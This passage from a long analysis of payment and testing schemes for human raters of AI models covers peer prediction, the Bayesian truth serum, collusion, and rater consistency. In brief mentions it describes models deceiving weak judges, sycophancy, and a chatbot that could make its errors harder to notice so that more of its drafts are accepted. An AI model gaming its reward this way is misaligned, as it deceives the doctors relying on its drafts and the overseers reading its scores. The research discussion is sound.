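Collusion is a worse problem. If all the doctors always report the longer answer, each earns 93 cents a pair, compared with an average of 79 cents if all are honest. Jurca and Faltings proved that in the simplest case, where two people each report on one yes-or-no item, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty (recounted in Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016, *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*).

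### Answers more common than people predicted

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the collector to know the probabilities. Each doctor answers the question and also predicts what percentage of doctors will give each answer. Her answer then scores

ln(share of doctors who gave it / geometric mean of the shares they predicted)

If 40% of doctors give an answer and they had predicted that 25% would, the answer scores ln 1.6, or about 0.47. If they had predicted 50%, it would score ln 0.8, or about −0.22. Even a popular answer scores zero if the doctors predicted its popularity correctly. The full method also scores each doctor on the accuracy of her predictions, which gives her a reason to make them carefully.

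Why the honest answer should be the surprisingly common one is less obvious. A doctor who prefers the shorter answer expects 40% of her colleagues to agree. She also knows that those who disagree will predict only 26%, so the average prediction should fall between the two, at about 31%. The shorter answer should therefore turn out more common than predicted. A doctor who prefers the longer answer reasons the same way about hers. If the shares turn out as each doctor expects, the scores are these:

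| | Score for reporting the shorter answer | Score for reporting the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who prefers the shorter answer | +0.27 | −0.13 |
| Doctor who prefers the longer answer | −0.11 | +0.05 |

The doctor does better by being honest even though she knows she is in the minority. The argument works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Psychologists have repeatedly found that they do, and call this tendency the false-consensus effect. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) identifies it as the basis of the method.

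Prelec's theorem needs more than that tendency. It assumes that people all start with the same beliefs and update them only on their own opinions, so people who give the same answer also make the same prediction. It also assumes a sample so large that no single answer matters. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, admit that real surveys are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions, since predictions vary considerably even among people who share an opinion.

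Collusion pays less here than under peer prediction. In the standard version the scores always add up to zero, so doctors who all agree to choose the longer answer earn no more in total than honest ones, though they still avoid the work of reading the answers.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Raters usually judge many items, and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) used this to make blind agreement worthless. Their rule pays a doctor when she and a colleague match on an item they both judged, then compares her answer on a second item with his answer on a third:

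pay = (1 if they match on the shared item) − (1 if they match across the two unrelated items)

A match between two raters' answers to unrelated items can only reflect chance or habit. Suppose two raters work independently, each is right 80% of the time, and half the correct answers are "yes". Their answers match 68% of the time on shared items (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time across unrelated ones, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. Two raters who always say "yes" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

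The rule also reverses the results of grading on plain agreement. The table uses three questions from the earlier comparison of a careful rater with one who always gave the common answer, with $1 for a match.

| What the collector asks | Careful, honest rater | Rater who always gives the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better, when 70% prefer the longer one? | 64 − 58 = 6 cents | 70 − 70 = 0 |
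| Does the answer mention the hospital, when half do? | 82 − 50 = 32 cents | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Does the answer mention the hospital, when 95% do? | 82 − 76 = 6 cents | 86 − 86 = 0 |

In the last row, a doctor who thinks the hospital is missing expects only 36% of colleagues to report the same. But colleagues report a missing hospital on 14% of answers overall, so over a long batch each such report earns her an average of 22 cents (36 − 14). Not reporting it would lose her an average of 22 cents (64 − 86).

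The rule works only if raters don't know which items the collector will compare, and if nothing except their judgment of an item distinguishes it from the rest. On yes-or-no questions, no strategy then pays better than honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that raters would earn just as much if they all swapped "yes" and "no". However, they would have to organise this for no extra pay.

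The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule is easier to game when doctors grade on a scale. If one doctor gives an answer 2 out of 5, her colleague is more likely than usual to give it a 2, but also a 1 or a 3. Doctors can then earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1, because their grades match more often. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another's answers to 104 questions. The condition that makes the rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

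Their own rule, correlated agreement, counts two grades as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would produce, that is, when

P(she reports i and he reports j) − P(she reports i) × P(he reports j) > 0

A 2 and a 3 now count as a match, so doctors gain nothing by merging them. No strategy pays more than honesty, and giving every answer the same grade earns nothing. But a doctor may lose nothing by reporting a 2 as a 3 if both match the same set of colleagues' grades. Roughly half of the 104 questions had at least one such pair of grades. A collector who has to estimate which grades count as matches also needs many items. In Shnayder and colleagues' bound, the number of items rises with the cube of the number of grades, so going from two grades to five multiplies it by about 16.

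These payment rules reward honesty more convincingly than effort. In the first row of the table, reading carefully earns the doctor 6 cents a pair more than clicking the longer answer, but skimming saves her 75 cents' worth of time. To make careful reading worthwhile, the collector would have to pay more than $12.50 a match and deduct the same amount for each chance match. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several rules on three million student assessments and found that extra effort earned little under any of them because students disagreed so often.

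A collector might prefer to give the best scorers a bonus rather than pay for every match. The theory doesn't cover this, because it deals with average pay. A doctor who wants to finish in the top tenth may do better with a riskier strategy, even if its average is lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, under which an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. They find that no existing rule meets it without strong assumptions, and they propose a new rule, enforced agreement, that does so for yes-or-no questions.

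### What people do under these rules

Weaver and Prelec ran the most encouraging experiments. They asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so claiming to recognise one showed dishonesty or carelessness. The table gives the results for 117 students, who learned after each item how much they had earned.

| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
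|---|---|---|
| 25 cents an item | 58% | 24% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| 25 cents an item, plus 25 cents for each one recognised | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum, plus 25 cents for each one recognised | 56% | 16% |

Paying people by the truth serum almost cancelled the effect of a direct bribe to exaggerate. In another test with a smaller bribe, people paid this way claimed to recognise 21% of the invented items, while people who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52%. The truth serum may also have made people work more carefully. In a laboratory version, those paid by it spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire, almost a minute longer than the others.

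The instructions said that an MIT professor had invented a score that rewards the truth, so participants may have responded to the claim rather than to the payments. To test this, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the payments with no explanation and no request for honesty. These participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed no more than the informed group had. This is good evidence that the payments themselves had an effect, although the group was small and Prelec was testing his own invention.

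Larger studies found similar results. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues found that the truth serum improved honesty in big online surveys where they knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed. In *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists, who admitted to more bad practices when given an incentive to tell the truth. The increase was greatest for the practices they found hardest to defend. Nobody knows how many had actually used these practices, so the increase shows greater honesty only if psychologists normally under-report them.

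*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on a task closer to rating model answers, in which online workers classified the content of a website. Most of the incentives had little effect. Workers were more accurate when the pay scheme made them think about how their peers would answer. One such scheme described the truth serum to them, and the description may have worked simply by making them think harder.

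*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested the peer truth serum, a simpler rule that needs no predictions. It pays workers more for matching another worker's answer when the collector expects that answer to be rare. The rule corrected biases that workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues found that peer prediction can discourage the honesty it is meant to encourage. They recruited more than 3,000 people on MTurk to play a game in small groups. In each round, the players in a group secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house, then claimed to have one kind or the other. They were paid based on how their claims compared. In one version, an honest group would have earned an average of $0.91 a round, while a group that always named the same sweet would have earned $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the sweet. Most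 players learned to name the same one. When the researchers changed the payments so that this no longer worked, players stopped doing it but still didn't become honest. When pay didn't depend on other people's claims, most players told the truth throughout.

The game made collusion easy. Groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, saw a summary of one another's claims, and had the payment table in front of them. The instructions also made clear that a player could claim either sweet. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* adds that nobody had told the players honesty could be an equilibrium. Weaver and Prelec's participants, by contrast, worked alone and never saw a formula.

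A collector can copy those conditions by keeping raters apart and describing the rule in words. But in the sweet game, telling the truth took no more work than lying, and a collector can't copy that. Raters who have to read two long answers to judge honestly have a further reason to settle on a shortcut, and those on a long contract have months to find one.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these rules is limited and generally weak, and that businesses shouldn't adopt them yet. He blames the rules' complexity, since a payment can't motivate people who don't understand how their answers affect it. The students whose payments weren't explained are a partial exception, because they learned from feedback on dozens of items.

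### Language models as subjects and as judges

Recent work has applied these rules to language models more than to the people who rate them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to test models. One model answers a question, and a second model, acting as judge, predicts what a third will answer. The first model is scored on how much its answer improves that prediction. When the judge was much weaker than the models it was testing, this method resisted deception better than asking the judge to grade the answers directly.

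The approach could also extend peer prediction to written work. Two doctors' reviews of a chatbot's answer never match word for word, so a collector can't count matches. But a language model can estimate how much one review helps to predict the other. A doctor's score could drop if she leaves out a fault that the other reviewer is likely to mention. She could also raise her score by repeating remarks that every reviewer makes, unless the collector first subtracts what anyone could have predicted from the chatbot's answer alone.

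*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward to discourage a model from agreeing with users just to agree. It scores responses in groups of 64, treating each response as one survey respondent's answer. Responses from one model are much more alike than answers from 64 doctors, so an error that the model makes consistently would look like an honest consensus.

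*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of how to measure fairness in algorithms, paid human participants. It asked Prolific workers with university degrees how different people were from one another, based on information about them, and what risk scores would be fair. On the first question, the 10% of participants with the highest truth serum scores earned a $5 bonus. Zhang and colleagues' stronger guarantee is meant for this kind of prize. The truth serum needs multiple-choice answers, so where participants had to give a number, the bonus went instead to the most detailed and persuasive explanations, which aren't necessarily the most honest.

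Nobody appears to have published a test that used any of these rules to pay people for comparing chatbot answers. The rules all assume that raters care only about their pay, so they offer little protection against a rater who wants to change the model and will give up a few dollars to do it.

### The expert few others agree with

In the earlier example, one doctor in ten is a haematologist. If two-thirds of the haematologists notice a dangerous drug interaction that everyone else misses, about 7% of all the doctors will call the answer dangerous.

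Under the truth serum, their score depends on what the other doctors predict. If the others have no idea that anything could be wrong, they might predict that 2% will object. The warning then scores ln(7/2), or 1.25, while "safe" scores slightly below zero. But if the others have seen colleagues raise false alarms and predict 10%, the same warning scores −0.36. The truth serum therefore protects experts best when the majority doesn't suspect it is missing something.

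The method would pay just as well for a mistaken belief that 7% of doctors share and the rest have never heard of. The score measures surprise, so a collector still needs someone to check whether the surprising answer is right, but it can help the collector choose which answers to check. According to Gao and colleagues, Prelec and Seung used the method in 2006 to infer correct answers even where most people's judgments were wrong.

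Subtracting chance agreement protects these experts less. Suppose the doctors call 15% of all answers dangerous, mostly for obvious faults, but only 7% of them object to answers with the hidden interaction, which look polished. A haematologist who calls one of these answers dangerous loses an average of 8 cents (7 − 15), and would gain 8 cents by calling it safe. Under this rule, a rare report pays only if colleagues make it more often than usual on the same items. The earlier remedy of comparing haematologists with one another works here too, because two-thirds of them object to these answers.

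If the collector knows who the experts are, it can also pay other people to predict the experts' answers. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people on Prolific made forecasts on ten questions. One group learned that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no incentive for accuracy. Doctors paid to predict the answers of a panel of haematologists would have a reason to look for drug interactions, but they would also learn to copy the panel's prejudices.

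### When raters share a shortcut

Like agreement checks, these rules can't correct a mistake that raters all make honestly. Most of Weaver and Prelec's invented items fooled fewer people under the truth serum, but "interjunction", which resembles the real word "interjection", still fooled 54%.

Shared shortcuts are more dangerous because raters can choose them. Shnayder and colleagues warn that raters may earn more by coordinating on something other than the judgment the collector wants. Answer length is an obvious candidate. Suppose the collector records each choice as "left" or "right" and puts the longer answer on either side at random. Choices on different pairs then match half the time. If all the other doctors are honest, a doctor who reads carefully earns 14 cents a pair (64 − 50), while one who clicks the longer answer without reading earns 20 cents (70 − 50). If everyone clicks the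 longer answer, each earns 50 cents.

Recording the same clicks as "longer" or "shorter" restores the payoffs in the first row of the earlier table, where skimming earns nothing and reading earns 6 cents. The collector can therefore remove the reward for a shortcut by changing how it records the answers, but only if it has thought of that shortcut.

A chatbot is a shortcut of the second kind, because its answers follow no simple pattern that the collector could correct for. In the next table, the questions are yes-or-no, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. The doctors and the chatbot are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The collector pays $1 for each match and subtracts chance agreement.

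| Colleagues who ask the same chatbot | Average pay for her own judgment | Average pay for the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| A third | 18 cents | 29 cents |
| All | 18 cents | 50 cents |

Even the first doctor to use the chatbot loses no pay, and she saves time. Using it pays more with each colleague who joins her, even though the chatbot is no more accurate than they are.

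The truth serum has a similar weakness if the practice is secret. When many doctors give the chatbot's answer and the others don't expect it, that answer becomes surprisingly common and earns a high score. Something similar happened in Weaver and Prelec's laboratory experiment, among people who were paid for saying they recognized items and not by the truth serum. So many claimed to know invented items, and so few expected others to, that the formula would have rewarded the false claims.

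A collector can catch this only with information from outside the group. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth, which means paying experts again, but for far fewer items. The collector could also test popular chatbots on the pairs and choose gold questions that the chatbots get wrong. A doctor who fails those but passes the other gold questions has probably been asking a chatbot.

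## Testing whether a stated judgment is real, and recording real decisions

Gold questions, scoring rules and peer prediction can give a doctor a reason to report her opinion, but they can't create one if she has none. If she has to choose between two equally good chatbot greetings, her click looks the same as the one she made after thinking hard about the warfarin patient, and a bigger reward for honesty wouldn't change that.

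Survey researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who rate AI models often do the same.

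### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings by what produced them. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Each row of the table shows one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Reply | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | A standard greeting in return for "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
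| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, from whatever came to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A slip, or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Agreement that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

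They advise collectors to discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and to treat constructed preferences with caution while improving the question. Measurement artefacts need a clearer task or better screening. Only genuine preferences justify building a model that treats users differently based on their values, because training on the other three kinds would make it copy differences that don't exist.

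A collector can find out which kind of rating it has by asking the same person an equivalent question twice. The doctor could rate the same answer again a week later, rate a reworded version, or see the same pair with left and right swapped. If she picks the left-hand answer both before and after the swap, she has no preference between the two texts. The collector can also compare her ratings of different items that involve the same value, such as several answers that all put caution ahead of convenience.

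A doctor who has misread the instructions would pass all of these tests. If she thinks "helpful" means comforting and the collector meant informative, she will give the same ratings next week, whatever order the items appear in. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing some raters about how they understood the criteria, and using statistical tests that show whether an item works differently for different groups.

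### How often people contradict themselves

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to closely matching material. That number overstates the problem, because only 65 of the cases involved the same reply. In most of the others, the person had seen two different replies to the same message and may have been right to score them differently. Of the 44 cases in which the message, reply and model were identical, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

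These figures cover only people who contradicted themselves, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply, which largely explains why they found that every contradiction about a greeting was a non-attitude. Someone might also rate a greeting 50 one day because it is ordinary and 100 the next because nothing is wrong with it. That inconsistency would come from the scale, and it might disappear if the collector asked for comparisons instead.

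Rewording gave clearer results. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent.

| Subject of both requests | Average scores for the two wordings | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
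| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the app case, more than a fifth of people changed their scores a lot, but the changes cancelled out, so averaging many raters would lose little. The changes didn't cancel out in the reactor case, where the wording that mentioned ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher than the one about maximising power output, a difference that more raters would not remove. One person gave the first wording 100 and the second 0.

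It is an error only if the requests really are equivalent, and a single researcher decided that they were. A person who knows little about reactors could reasonably find the request to maximise power less alarming. In the app pair, one version specified that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses and the other asked for detailed steps, which some people may have thought more dangerous. Because there were only three pairs, the overall rate of 16.7% is weak evidence about other subjects.

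### What removing inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix supports a smaller effect from filtering out the most inconsistent raters than they claim. They claim that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. An effect that large would mean that much of what a safety model learns depends on people who don't know what they think.

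The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority. Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but removing the inconsistent raters flipped only the 17, or 11.3%. Some verdicts would also flip if a collector removed half the raters at random, because many requests scored close to the cut-off of 50, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

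The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It doesn't use repeated or reworded requests. For each rater and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, it is

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size

Suppose two people rate four requests. Two are about children and two are about money, and each pair has one harmless request and one dangerous one. The first person judges each request on its content. The second thinks anything about children is dangerous and anything about money is fine.

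| | Children, harmless | Children, dangerous | Money, harmless | Money, dangerous | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the content | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Judges the topic | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The better rater counts as inconsistent by this measure. The example is extreme, but Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to contain such differences. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose a final set that covers the whole range. People's ratings correlated fairly well with the intended levels (0.59). Much of the variation within a theme is therefore what a careful rater should produce.

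This could also explain why the less consistent raters were more lenient. If a rater scores nearly every request about a serious subject close to 100, those scores can't vary much. A rater who makes exceptions for harmless questions gets a lower average and a higher inconsistency score. Removing that second rater would make the model more cautious, and the collector might wrongly conclude that the data had improved.

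Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and personality explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a collector can't screen for it at recruitment. Repetition and rewording tests don't share this measure's flaw, so they are better grounds for discarding a rating.

### Asking the same person twice

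Small studies suggest that people repeat firm judgments when asked again but often change slight ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They repeated "slightly better" choices so unreliably that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called an answer "much better". This makes the test more reliable but also easier, because two good models probably differ on the close pairs.

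Asking raters to repeat a judgment can also show that their disagreement with each other isn't due to carelessness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Yet different people agreed only modestly on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each person apparently had a fairly stable idea of similarity, but their ideas differed. They agreed more about similarity of form (0.61) than of meaning (0.33), which suggests that a more specific question would help.

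Liu and colleagues, whose check for guessing is to show a rater some pairs twice, also work out how it compares with checking by an expert. In their model, the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of pairs she attends to, as before, and δ (delta) measures how unsettled her judgment is on those pairs. If δ is 0.02, a fully attentive doctor repeats 99% of her answers, while one who guesses on a fifth of her pairs repeats 89%.

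When an expert checks her instead, the chance that they agree is 1/2 + cη/2, where c depends on how clear-cut the pairs are. It is 0.64 on pairs where nine in ten careful doctors and the expert lean the same way, and 0.16 where only seven in ten do. The table uses these formulas to estimate how many checks it takes to tell the two doctors apart when the two error rates (accusing a careful doctor and clearing a careless one) add up to about 10%.

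| Type of check | Careful doctor matches | Doctor who guesses on a fifth matches | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (nine in ten agree) | 82% | 76% | About 440 |
| Expert, close pairs (seven in ten agree) | 58% | 56% | About 10,000 |
| Same pairs again | 99% | 89% | About 50 |

Repetition does so well because the doctor's first answer predicts her second much better than anyone else's answer would. Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each setting, and repetition also beat the theoretical best for any expert check across a wide range of sample sizes. Its advantage was greatest on the dataset with the most close calls. They have not tested it on paid raters.

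The formula also shows that repeating questions can't distinguish unsettled views from inattention. A doctor who reads everything but has unsettled views on close pairs (η = 1, δ = 0.2) repeats 90% of her answers. So does a doctor with perfectly settled views who ignores a fifth of her pairs (η = 0.8, δ = 0). Better pay might make the second doctor read more, but it wouldn't help the first. A "no preference" button would help separate them, because an honest doctor could press it on the close pairs instead of inventing a choice.

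Repetition also becomes less informative once money depends on it. Liu and colleagues would base bonuses on the repeat rate, but a doctor can raise hers by keeping notes or asking the same chatbot both times. Very high consistency can also be a warning sign. For *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's narrative function, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often changed the labels, typically starting a function one segment earlier or later. AI models started the functions in the same places every time. Shvets suggests that supposedly human labels this stable may come from a model. One expert and three myths are too few to establish how much a careful person's labels should vary, but a collector could measure that for its own task under supervision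 and be suspicious of anyone whose labels vary far less.

Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 items at 50 cents each would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That many repeats will only catch someone who is mostly guessing, because a rater who would repeat their answer 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

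### When the choice has consequences

A judgment can be stable and still differ from what the person would do if it mattered. Economists have studied this difference by asking people what they would pay for something, then asking the same people or others to pay with real money. People usually offer more when the payment is imaginary, which economists call hypothetical bias.

Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias vary. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found that the median imaginary payment was 1.35 times the real one. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experiments, and Murphy and colleagues put the average overstatement in that analysis at about three times. Much of the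 gap may come from comparing a median with an average, because a few studies found very large overstatements. If nine studies find a ratio of 1.35 and a tenth finds 15, the median is 1.35 and the average is 2.7. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, found a factor of two. For ordinary consumer goods the bias is smaller, at 21% on average according to *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, and it grows with the value of the product.

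None of these studies involved rating AI models, where the bias wouldn't always matter. If a doctor values both answers 35% too highly, she still ranks them correctly. But the bias could matter when one answer has a drawback that wouldn't affect her. Suppose a patient has a mild headache and no injury, and one answer is to go to hospital while the other is to rest and call if it gets worse. Going to hospital would take up his evening and might leave him with a large bill. A rater who faces neither may prefer more caution than she would accept for herself. Similarly, she may prefer a longer answer than she would read at the end of a shift.

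Economists have tried warning people about the bias before they answer, which they call cheap talk. They have also tried certainty correction, which means counting a "yes" only from people who are sure of it, much as the memory study kept only the "much better" choices. Alfnes, Yue and Jensen propose using people's wish to be consistent. A collector might apply this by telling a programmer that she will later have to work with code of the kind she is rating. Honesty oaths cost little, but they worked much less well than the truth serum in Weaver and Prelec's experiment.

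The evidence is mixed on whether asking people to choose, rather than to state an amount, reduces the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in studies that asked people to choose. But the analysis of consumer goods found that indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices among products, overestimated real payments more than direct questions did. A collector therefore can't assume that comparisons are free of the bias.

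The most direct remedy is to make the choice binding. Suppose a programmer who earns $100 an hour compares two versions of a piece of code and has to use the one she picks in her own project. Reading carefully takes three extra minutes, worth $5. If she skims, she picks the worse version 30% of the time, and repairing a bad choice takes two hours, worth $200. Skimming therefore saves her $5 of time but leads to an average of $60 in repairs.

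The collector could also select some of the choices at random afterwards and make only those binding. If one in ten counts, skimming costs the rater $6 on average, which is just enough to make careful reading worthwhile. If one in twenty counts, skimming costs her $3 on average, and she is better off skimming. Binding choices also require a rater who will use the result and can safely accept a mistake, so a collector could not use them to let a doctor's choice determine what a bleeding patient is told.

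### Recording work that people do anyway

A collector that can't make choices binding can look for decisions that were already binding. Santy and colleagues worry that pay drives out people's interest in the work. They would define good data by its "naturalness", meaning that it reflects how people behave in their normal activities. They want this even for the small, specialised datasets that collectors usually commission.

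OpenAI has begun collecting such work. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which draws on a Wired report, the company and the data supplier Handshake AI asked contractors for work from past or current jobs and the request that prompted it. Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* adds that they wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code, not summaries. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026) describes the aim as testing how well AI performs real jobs.

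A report that a consultant wrote in 2023 for a client who needed it has an advantage over anything she writes for a collector today, because she couldn't have adjusted it to please a laboratory that hadn't yet asked for it. Payment can still affect which report she uploads. She will probably choose one she is proud of, which would leave the collection with few of the rushed jobs that make up much of office work. If OpenAI pays by the file, some contractors may also have a chatbot write a "past" report and the client request that supposedly prompted it.

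Incentives also shape real work. A doctor's notes may list every test she considered because an insurer will pay for the tests or a lawyer may read the notes. Her message to a patient may be two lines long because she had forty others to answer. A model that imitates both would learn to practise defensive medicine and to write short messages whether or not the patient understands them. Natural behaviour can also be bad, as the unannounced visits to clinics in Bihar showed.

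People's reactions to an AI model's suggestions are another record of real decisions. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 replies to patients, ten of which contain a serious error. Doctors read 60% of the drafts and correct every error they read. They correct six drafts and send the other 94 unchanged, four of them with errors. The collector can learn a lot from a correction, since it takes effort and the doctor must have read the draft. An accepted draft is weak evidence, because its chance of being free of serious errors has risen only from 90% to 96%. If the collector trains the chatbot to get more drafts accepted, the chatbot could improve its score by making its errors harder to notice. Corrections can also mislead, because a doctor may change a sound sentence to suit her clinic's house style or its lawyers.

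Recording people as they work captures steps that a finished document leaves out, such as the sources they checked and the versions they abandoned. But these people know they are being recorded, unlike the author of an old report. The Tanzanian doctors soon returned to their usual habits while being observed, but their observers had no power over them. Meta records its staff's clicks and keystrokes, and its AI-related layoffs give them more reason to stay on guard. Some may follow the official procedure whenever the software is running.

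Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether real work trains a better model than commissioned work from the same experts. A collector could ask contractors who upload an old report to write a new one for a similar request, then train one model on the old reports and another on the new ones. Clients could judge the two models' reports without knowing which model wrote which.

The need for permission may limit the use of real work as training data more than quality does. A consultant's report usually belongs to her employer or client, and the people named in it never agreed to its use in training a model. OpenAI tells contractors to remove confidential and personal details before uploading files and offers a tool to help. Storyboard18 reports that legal experts see serious risks in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. Contractors paid for uploads also have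 little reason to judge a file too sensitive to share.

Removing details can also spoil the data. If the doctor uploads her real exchange with the warfarin patient, she should delete anything that could identify the patient, which may include the patient's age, other illnesses and how she was injured. Without the injury, the advice to go straight to hospital looks like an overreaction, and a model trained on the exchange could learn to send everyone with a headache to the emergency department.
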